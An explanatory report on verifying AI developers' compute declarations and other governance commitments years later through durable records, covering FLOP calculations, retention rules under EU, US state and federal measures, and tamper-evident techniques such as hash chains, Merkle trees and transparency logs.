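# Verifying AI Governance Commitments Through Durable, Auditable Records

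## What does it mean to verify a commitment from records?

A governance commitment is a company's or state's duty or promise, under a law, treaty or voluntary pledge on advanced AI, to do something, such as report a large training run, or to refrain from something. Verifying a commitment means establishing whether the party kept it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, defines verification as the problem of demonstrating to one actor that another is complying with rules they have both agreed on. A verifier can check compliance during the activity or years after it has ended. Later checks depend on records made at the time and on whether anyone can still trust them.

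Suppose a developer of large AI models announces in January 2027 that none of its 2026 training runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a run is the model's training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call training compute the best proxy available before deployment for what a model may be able to do. A 2023 US executive order used a figure of 10^26 FLOP, and the EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25. In 2031, a regulator asks whether the developer's announcement was true. By then the developer has scrapped the chips it used, and most of the engineers who ran them work elsewhere.

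The announcement is a declaration, meaning a statement by a company or state about its own activities. The developer is the declaring party and the regulator is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the computer security terms "Prover" and "Verifier", though a Prover may falsely claim to comply. A record is evidence made at or near the time of the activity and kept, so that a verifier can check the declaration against it. Archivists use a similar definition, "information created, received, and maintained as evidence" (Queen Mary University of London, *ISO 15489*). Custody is the responsibility for holding a record, controlling access to it and accounting for everything done to it. The developer may well have custody of its own logs from 2026 to 2031.

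A developer's declaration that it has met a commitment is not evidence that it has. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that laws in several jurisdictions now require developers to report on their own systems, but that this reporting does not replace outside checks.

### The arithmetic behind the declaration

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the usual way of computing a run's size from hardware:

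training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose the developer's largest run in 2026 used 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips reached 40% of their theoretical peak in practice. The European Commission puts the peak of an H100 at 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Multiplying these figures gives about 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below the limit. This result depends on the number of chips, the length of the run, the utilisation and the peak speed, and each of these needs its own records.

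| Term | Value in the example | Records that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 24,000 | Chip inventory, purchase or rental invoices, job logs with the chips assigned to each job |
| Peak FLOP per second | 989 × 10^12 | Manufacturer's specification, training configuration with the number format |
| Utilisation | 40% | Utilisation logs for the whole run, training logs of data processed per second |
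| Seconds | 7,776,000 (90 days) | Start and stop times in the job logs, power data as a cross-check |

The chip inventory and the dates are the easiest of these to reconstruct in 2031, but they are not enough to show whether the run stayed under the limit. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. Over that range, the same chips running for the same 90 days give anything from 3.7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run crosses the limit at about 54%. The number format, which a single line in a configuration file can set, matters as much. Chips work roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. At 40% utilisation, the run would therefore stay under the limit in 16-bit but exceed it in 8-bit, at about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

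A developer's compute total also depends on what it counts. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The European Commission lets developers leave this repetition out, but wants them to include the compute used to generate training data with another model if the data are not public, even for samples they discarded. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving such reusable data out. If our developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data, its total is 1.04 × 10^26 under the Commission's rule and 7.4 × 10^25 under Erben and colleagues' rule. Both totals can be honest, so a verifier in 2031 needs the counting rule as well as the count. The Commission expects developers to document their method,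 assumptions and uncertainties.

A second estimate can serve as a check. For many language models, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 24.6 trillion tokens comes to 7.4 × 10^25, which agrees with the hardware figure. But Erben and colleagues report that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only when it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. For a run this close to the limit, agreement between the two estimates therefore offers only limited reassurance.

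### Correctness and completeness

So far the verifier has checked one run that the developer disclosed. Baker and colleagues, building on an International Atomic Energy Agency framework, require declarations to be both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it omits nothing that belongs in it. Our developer might list four runs for 2026, each below 10^26 FLOP and with excellent records, but leave out a fifth that used twice the limit. The list would be correct but incomplete, and the developer's announcement would be false.

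Completeness is harder to verify because the claim is negative. If the developer had declared that it tested a model on 3 March 2026, one good record of the test could confirm it. No single record can confirm that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A missing log doesn't prove that no run took place, because someone could have deleted it. The verifier therefore has to establish what the chips were doing all year and check whether that left enough capacity for any other run.

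It is easy to calculate how much room incomplete records leave for a violation. If the developer had 100,000 H100s throughout 2026, it had 876 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. At 60% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 47 million chip-hours, a little over 5% of the total. Records that explain 90% of the chip-hours leave enough unexplained for one violation and most of a second. Verification therefore also requires records of customer traffic, failed experiments and idle time, none of which the declaration mentions. Explaining the use of all available chip-hours is called compute accounting.

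Even a full list of jobs can mislead if it doesn't show how they are connected. Two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each stay below the limit, but if the second starts from the finished weights (parameter values) of the first, the European Commission's rule counts them together, and the resulting model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The logs therefore have to show what each run started from.

Exclusion works only for chips the verifier knows about. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, with a second processor inside that could support the claim that no model above a threshold was ever trained on a particular set of devices. A hidden data centre lies outside that set, which is why *Verification methods for international AI agreements* treats unauthorised data centres as a separate violation to detect,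 alongside unauthorised training runs.

### What a record needs in order to count in 2031

A record that people will rely on years later needs a known origin, and any change to it must be detectable. The set it belongs to must have no gaps, and someone must be able to find and read the record. Any one of these properties can fail while the others hold. Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (2017), which adopts the international standard on records management, similarly names authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability as the characteristics of an authoritative record. The two lists do not match exactly, because gaps are a defect of a collection, and a verifier can miss them when looking at any single document.

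The first thing to check is a record's origin. The verifier receives a spreadsheet that gives the utilisation of the 90-day run as 40%. The figure is right and nobody has changed the file since it was created, but no one can show whether the cluster's software exported it in 2026 or an employee typed it in 2030, when questions began. Under the UN Archives glossary, a record is authentic only if one can prove that it is what it purports to be and that its purported author made it at the purported time. The spreadsheet doesn't meet this definition because no one can prove who made it or when.

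Suppose a verifier recovers the job log from the cluster's own storage, so its origin is beyond doubt, but an administrator with write access has edited one digit. The run used 34,000 chips, and the log now lists 24,000. The edit lowers the compute calculated from the log from 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP to 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Records can have gaps even when nobody has been dishonest. Every surviving log may be genuine and unaltered, while an automatic clean-up has deleted the logs for three weeks of October. A developer with 100,000 chips could use about 50 million chip-hours in that time, enough for the run it says it never made. The verifier cannot conclude that the run took place, but can no longer rule it out.

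The most frustrating case may be when all the records survive but nobody can use them. The logs might be on backup tapes in the format of a monitoring product that no longer exists, or the developer might have encrypted them and lost the key. In a more ordinary case, the log opens normally but lists jobs by names like "c7-retry-3", and the table that linked those names to models is gone.

### Hashes and digital signatures

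Two cryptographic tools help establish where a record came from and whether it has been altered. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file, made by a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one digit gives a very different one, and finding a second file with the same string is meant to be infeasible.

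Suppose the developer computes the hash of its 2026 job log in January 2027 and sends the verifier only the hash. In 2031 it hands over the log, and the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the hash it received earlier. If an administrator changed 34,000 to 24,000 at any time after January 2027, the hashes will not match. The hash acts as a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the content of a document without revealing it. This is a different sense of the word from a governance commitment. If the file held only a single compute figure, the verifier could hash every plausible figure until one matched. To prevent this, the developer must add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and keep that string for as long as the file.

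All of this depends on storing the hash where the developer cannot change it. A hash stored next to the log protects very little, because whoever edits the log can also replace the hash.

A digital signature also shows who approved a file. The signer publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key, which they use to compute a value from the file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. A cloud company could sign the monthly usage logs of the developer's rented chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips could also supply signed measurements of their own activity during a training run. A signed statement from a chip or other device about what it ran is called an attestation.

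A signature does not prove when a log was written. If the developer still has its 2026 key in 2031, it can write a new log, put an old date on it and sign it. The deposited hash solves this problem because it proves that the file existed by January 2027, and Merkle trees and transparency logs extend the method to very large numbers of records. Neither signatures nor hashes can recover the missing weeks of October, make an obsolete format readable, or prevent a developer from writing a false log in 2026 and signing it promptly. To check for a false log, the verifier can compare it with power data or a cloud provider's bills, though Erben and colleagues caution that comparing documents cannot give complete assurance without access to the hardware.

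### Watching as it happens, or checking afterwards

Monitoring is the alternative to checking records afterwards. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify a government before they train a highly capable model, and compute providers check the notification before they grant access to the chips. Petrie and colleagues propose devices that could block a forbidden run. Monitoring can therefore prevent a violation that a check in 2031 could only expose, although the prospect of exposure may deter a developer in 2026.

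Some governance commitments can only be verified after the fact. Nobody can confirm that no training run in 2026 exceeded a limit until the year is over. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer's knowledge of a single run's size becomes more certain from the first infrastructure plans onwards, but the final figure is certain only when training ends, typically two to six months after it starts. They add that this is too late for preventive governance. Fine-tuning can raise the total again afterwards.

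The other reason is the state of the technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a human inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware, and it suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both. If a chip ran in 2026 without such tools, installing them later won't reveal what it computed then. A verifier in 2031 would have to rely on former staff's memories and any logs kept by the developer, its cloud provider or its electricity supplier.

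## Which AI records must be kept today, by whom and for how long?

The law partly determines whether the developer's logs from 2026 will still exist in 2031. As of December 2026, the AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to write documents and publish them or give them to an authority. Some also set a retention period, from six months to ten years, for which records must be kept. None of these laws expressly requires a developer to keep the job logs and utilisation logs that a verifier could use to recalculate the size of a training run.

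The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems serve sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and border control, or perform safety functions in regulated products. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. California's law covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois have similar laws. The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed with President Trump.

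| Rule | Record | Custodian | Retention period | Who may demand it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | 10 years after release | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (same dates) | Automatic logs of a high-risk system in use | Provider, or deployer if it controls the logs | At least 6 months | National authorities | As above |
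| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Documentation of a general-purpose model, including training compute | Provider, plus an EU representative if the provider is outside the EU | None for the provider; 10 years for the representative (Article 54) | EU AI Office, national authorities | As above |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model and safety documentation; incident records | Signatory | 10 years after release; 5 years for incident records | EU AI Office | None of its own |
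| California SB 53, §22757.12 | Unredacted originals of published documents | Developer | 5 years | No right of access in that section; Attorney General enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, General Business Law Article 44-B (from 1 January 2027) | Unredacted originals of published documents | Developer | Apparently 5 years, as in California | Attorney General enforces; Department of Financial Services receives reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
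| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028) | Unredacted originals; audit results | Developer | 5 years for the originals; a separate duty for audit results | Auditor; the state receives the audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None named | None named | None | Nobody | None |

### The European Union

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before release, which under Annex IV includes the computing resources used to develop and train the system. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years, and each member state to decide how it will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt during that time. The logs under Articles 12 and 19 cover events while the system is in use, so they could help an investigator work out why a hiring tool rejected someone, but not how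 much compute went into training it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The high-risk rules therefore don't require our developer to keep its records from 2026.

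The rules for general-purpose models do apply. Our developer's largest declared run, at 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the developer releases the model in the EU, Article 53 requires technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include the training compute, training time and energy consumption. The provider must keep this documentation up to date, but Article 53 sets no retention period, and someone updating a file can easily overwrite the old version. The article also requires a public summary of the training content, again with no retention period.

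The retention rules are stricter for developers based outside the EU. They must appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 54 requires that representative to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. For developers based in the EU, Article 53 does not set a retention period or require anyone else to keep a copy.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills part of this gap for the companies that sign it. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, and Meta declined to sign it at the time. Measure 1.1 of the transparency chapter requires signatories to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after release. Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter sets the same period for descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and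 safeguards, and Measure 9.4 sets five years for records of serious incidents.

Suppose our developer signed the Code and released its model in the EU in November 2026. In 2031, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these rules, could demand the documentation, which would include the figure of 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP and how the developer calculated it. Article 91 also lets the Commission ask for additional information, which could include the job logs. But if the developer had deleted the logs in 2028, the AI Office would have nothing to check the figure against, and the deletion doesn't seem to break any record-keeping rule. A journalist or a foreign government probably couldn't get even the documentation, because Article 78 makes it confidential.

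The ten-year retention period for a model's documentation also starts on the day the model goes on the market. If the developer secretly trained a fifth model and never released it, that period would never begin.

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It mostly requires developers to publish documents, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (§22757.12(a)) and publish any material change to it within 30 days, with reasons. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model (§22757.12(c)). The statute does not require developers to keep old frameworks or reports, on their websites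 or in an archive, after publishing them.

The only retention duty in §22757.12 concerns redactions. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years (§22757.12(f)(2)). A developer that redacts nothing has no retention duty under this section. The provision doesn't specify when the five years start. If they start at publication, a developer that redacted a report in March 2026 could delete the original in March 2031 and be unable to produce it if a regulator asked for it that autumn.

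The transparency report must contain the model's release date, languages, intended uses and several similar items, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report does not have to include training compute, so even a complete original would not settle the question about compute.

SB 53 applies only to those who have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Suppose none of our developer's known models exceeded that threshold. If its announcement about 2026 is true, SB 53 does not apply and does not require it to keep any records. If it secretly trained a fifth model at twice the limit, SB 53 did apply and the developer may have violated it, but a regulator would need the developer's logs to find out. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since §22757.14 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every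 year and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls within them.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The office therefore has its own copies of these records, but §22757.13 exempts them from the state's public records law and doesn't require the office to keep them for any set period.

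Two other California bills cover the organisations and people who certify or audit AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. Both bills could improve audits, but auditors would still need developers to have kept useful records.

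### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a much stronger rule. It required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to SB 53 and apparently replaced this rule with California's narrower one on redacted text, so descriptions of the Act from 2025 are unreliable on retention. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a few weeks before our developer makes its announcement.

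Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

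Law firms describe the scope of this audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) takes it to cover compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, plus an assessment of the developer's internal controls. An auditor who checks only the framework can work largely from policies and risk assessments, while one who assesses all the obligations would also need incident logs, for example to see whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes.

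The Act's retention rules go a little beyond California's. Morrison Foerster reports the same five-year retention period for unredacted information, and the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists retention among the duties that apply to audit results. The summary also mentions an exemption from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders would depend mainly on what the developer publishes.

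No auditor has to examine anything at our developer before 2028, by which time its 2026 logs could be gone. Later audits would be more useful, because an auditor has to know which models exceed 10^26 operations to judge whether the framework covers them all. If the auditor recorded which models those were, a verifier in 2031 would have independent evidence about 2028 and later years.

The sponsors of the three state laws don't treat them as sufficient. In September 2026, they called on AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not specify what records the companies would have to keep for this.

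### Compute reporting under Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly required developers to report compute to the federal government. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. The report had to cover the training activity, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

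A second duty required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

Our developer's declared runs would have stayed below the model threshold, but its hardware would probably have exceeded the hardware threshold. If all 100,000 of its H100 chips were in one data centre, their combined peak would be 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the hardware threshold, and about 2 × 10^20 in 8-bit, well over it. The order counted any integer or floating-point operation, so the higher figure would presumably have applied. A federal agency would then have held a count of the developer's capacity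 that the developer could not edit, which a verifier needs for compute accounting. Agencies cannot destroy their records without approval from the National Archives, so the count might well have survived until 2031.

The reporting ended too soon to produce much of a series. The Commerce Department surveyed some companies in 2024, and in September of that year it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would also have covered activities planned for the next six months. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists the order as defunct. Any reports companies filed should still be in government files, but the Defense Production Act restricts their disclosure, and none can cover 2026.

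In June 2026, Trump brought back part of the idea in voluntary form when he ordered a process for government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the review lasts 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The White House then decided not to publish the framework for evaluating the models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). If a company declares in 2027 that its model passed the review, an outside verifier in 2031 might therefore not know what the review required.

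### The White House Accord

The main federal document on frontier AI is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers at length. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

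The Accord has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike these words from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. If a company only stated a belief about what it should do, no record from 2026 could show that it broke its word.

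On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on steps with deadlines, which are easier to check. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the White House announced the agreement on X, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the statement. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will implement the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, which is a weaker promise. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

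The deadlines give a verifier specific facts to check, such as whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December 2026. A dated contract would show this in 2031 if the company or the auditor still had it, but the Accord doesn't require either to keep it.

The Accord leaves almost everything else about records open too. It doesn't specify what the internal controls should log or in what form, who should hold the auditor's report, or whether the government sees it. The National Law Review adds that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results and sets no standards for the auditor's independence. Nor does the Accord require AI auditors to keep their notes after they report. US securities rules, by contrast, require accountants who audit a public company to keep their working papers for seven years, so that someone else can later see what they examined and how they reached their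 opinion.

Better record-keeping would still leave a gap for our example, because the audits cover model capabilities, alignment and behaviour, and none of the four layers covers the size of a training run. The companies have agreed to develop common standards, which could add compute records and a retention period, but these are not yet in place as of December 2026.

### How long should companies keep their records?

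Companies have good reasons to delete some records early. The most obvious is cost, though this varies greatly between types of record. If our developer recorded the utilisation of each of its 100,000 chips once a minute for a year, at 16 bytes per reading, the data would total about 840 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Snapshots, the saved copies of a model's weights during training, are far larger than compute logs. For a model with 500 billion parameters, a snapshot from which training can resume takes up roughly 8 terabytes, so a thousand take up about 8,000. Storing them for ten years would cost about $19 million at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, or about $1 million on slow archive storage at $1. The chips for the training run would cost about $104 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Cost is therefore a fair reason not to keep every snapshot on fast storage,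 but the compute logs are small enough that it is a poor reason not to keep them.

The privacy argument is strongest for records of what users typed. EU data protection law does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, and Article 19 of the AI Act makes its own logging rule subject to that law. For compute accounting, a verifier can usually work with the hourly volume of customer traffic without seeing the conversations. The developer could delete the text after a few weeks and keep the totals for years.

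Security is also a reason to delete snapshots. Anyone who steals one has a working model, and each additional year of storage gives thieves more time to try. SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. Logs of chips and job times are less dangerous, although a competitor can still use them to infer a company's research plans. Company lawyers also tend to favour deletion, since an opponent in a lawsuit can demand any records that still exist.

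The best argument for long retention comes from how the laws count compute. Under §22757.11 of SB 53, a model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose our developer takes its 2026 model, trained with 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and uses another 3 × 10^25 to train it further in 2031. The new total is 1.04 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model under California law. Nobody can verify that without the 2026 compute records, which are five years old by then, and anyone checking the total will need them again if the developer builds on the same model in 2035.

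A fixed retention period of five or even ten years suits compute records poorly, because they are needed for as long as anyone is still building on the model. The formula in New York's original bill, deployment plus five years, was better, and a legislature could extend it to cover every later model that starts from the same weights. This would cost a developer very little for the compute logs, which take up less than a terabyte a year. Snapshots and user data could have much shorter retention periods.

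## How can a record be made so that later changes show?

The hash that our developer deposits with the regulator in January 2027 makes any later change to its finished 2026 job log detectable. But the developer could edit the log freely until the deposit, and to prove a single line in 2031, it would have to hand over the whole log. Cryptographers had solved both problems by the early 1990s, and website security now relies on their solutions.

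### Chaining the entries

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, start from the scientist's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add or remove an entry without leaving traces. A hash chain does the same job for files. The developer hashes its first log entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and continues in this way:

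hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H stands for the hashing procedure. Each hash depends on its own entry and all the entries before it, so if an administrator changes entry 40 in a log of 5,000, hashes 40 to 5,000 all change.

The administrator could recompute those hashes in under a second, so a chain kept entirely inside the company can't show that the log is unchanged. Someone outside the company has to hold a later hash. A regulator with hash 5,000 can detect a change to any entry in the log. If the developer sends the regulator its latest hash every night, it has at most a day to rewrite an entry undetected.

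Haber and Stornetta chain together documents that different customers submit to a time-stamping service. Each customer's certificate includes data from the previous customer's request, so to back-date a document, the service would have to alter certificates that other customers already hold. The only remaining way to cheat is to prepare a fake chain so long that whoever checks it gives up before reaching the end.

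They also describe a version without a central service. The document's hash determines which members of a large group must sign and date it, and nobody can control which members that will be. If half the members were willing to lie and the rules required 60 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10^18 hashes before finding one that selected 60 liars.

### Merkle trees

Chains are slow to check because, to prove that entry 40 is in a log of about a million entries, the developer would have to supply data for every later entry. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used earlier for a different purpose.

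If there are eight job records, the developer hashes each one to get eight values, the leaves at the bottom of the tree. It then hashes the leaves in pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get a single top value. Changing any record changes the top value.

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the developer gives the verifier the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the hash that covers records 1 and 2, and the hash that covers records 5 to 8. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final value with the top value it already has. This proof, called an inclusion proof, discloses nothing about the other seven records except hashes.

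Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A verifier also needs to know that a growing log still contains everything it used to. Suppose the regulator received the top value in March, when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The developer supplies a consistency proof, which in this case is the single hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The regulator combines it with the March value, and if the result equals the new top value, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. For logs of other sizes the proof takes a few more hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives a maximum of log2(n) + 1, rounded up, for a log of n entries. For 1,048,576 entries, the limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

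### Publishing and dating the top value

Bayer and colleagues suggested printing each day's top value in a newspaper advertisement, so that many libraries would keep it on microfilm. A forger would then have to alter every copy. They also imagined a company that chains its own accounting records and regularly sends the latest value to an outside service, which combines many companies' values into one tree. Our developer could do the same with its job log.

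Publication proves that a record existed by a certain date. Proving that it was completed after a certain date requires including something in it that nobody could have known earlier. Public randomness beacons are a convenient source. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Chile, among others, run beacons that publish a new random 512-bit number every 30 or 60 seconds. If the developer's annual file contains the number from midnight on 31 December 2026 and the regulator receives the top value on 15 January 2027, the developer must have completed the file between those dates.

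The two dates apply only to the file, though, and the events it records may have happened much earlier or not at all. Haber and Stornetta point out that if time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp only shows that nobody back-dated the document. They make an exception for systems in which stamping is part of the event, such as a telephone exchange that can't connect the next call without data from the previous one. The software that assigns jobs to chips could work the same way, starting each job only after it has added the previous one to the chain.

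### Transparency logs on the web

The largest test of these methods is Certificate Transparency, which records web certificates in public, append-only logs. A certificate tells a browser which public key belongs to a website, and organisations called certification authorities issue them. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, the criminal may be able to impersonate the bank. The bank can find that certificate in the logs, although Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent the authority from issuing it.

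Anyone may submit a certificate, but authorities submit most of them. According to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023), an authority sends the details of a planned certificate to several logs before issuing it, and each log returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. Chrome and Safari don't trust unlogged certificates, so authorities have a strong reason to submit them. In March 2023, browsers rejected more than 150,000 certificates from a single week under these rules.

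AI records have no equivalent of the web browser, which can reject a certificate that hasn't been publicly logged. A developer that leaves a training run out of a log loses nothing unless a cloud provider refuses to start unlogged jobs or a regulator refuses to accept a model without receipts from the log.

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees and show one to the bank and the other to everyone else. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check. But the operator signs each tree's top value. If two people compare their signed values and find that they differ for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that the operator misbehaved. Laurie and colleagues call this comparison "gossip" and leave its design to others. Until someone provides it, they advise treating each log as a trusted third party. Receipts from several logs reduce the risk, because an authority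 would have to collude with all of them.

States might prefer to have no log operator. *The trust machine* (Burford, 2020) proposes that the parties to an arms control agreement each keep a copy of one shared ledger and add data only when enough of them agree. The proposal is conceptual and does not specify a design.

Public logs do not guarantee that bad web certificates are noticed quickly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina CA issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone exploited them. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only when outsiders told it, about eighteen months after the first was issued. iTnews' *Cert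 authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes the company as admitting, "We failed three times." Cloudflare's monitoring system did not alert it to certificates for numerical addresses, and its filters could not have separated these from the many legitimate ones.

Cloudflare operates logs and sells monitoring, so this case is discouraging for AI records. A website owner can at least read the certificates and recognise a wrong one. If a log of AI records contains only hashes, outsiders can confirm that entries arrive on time and never disappear, but can't tell whether an entry is suspicious.

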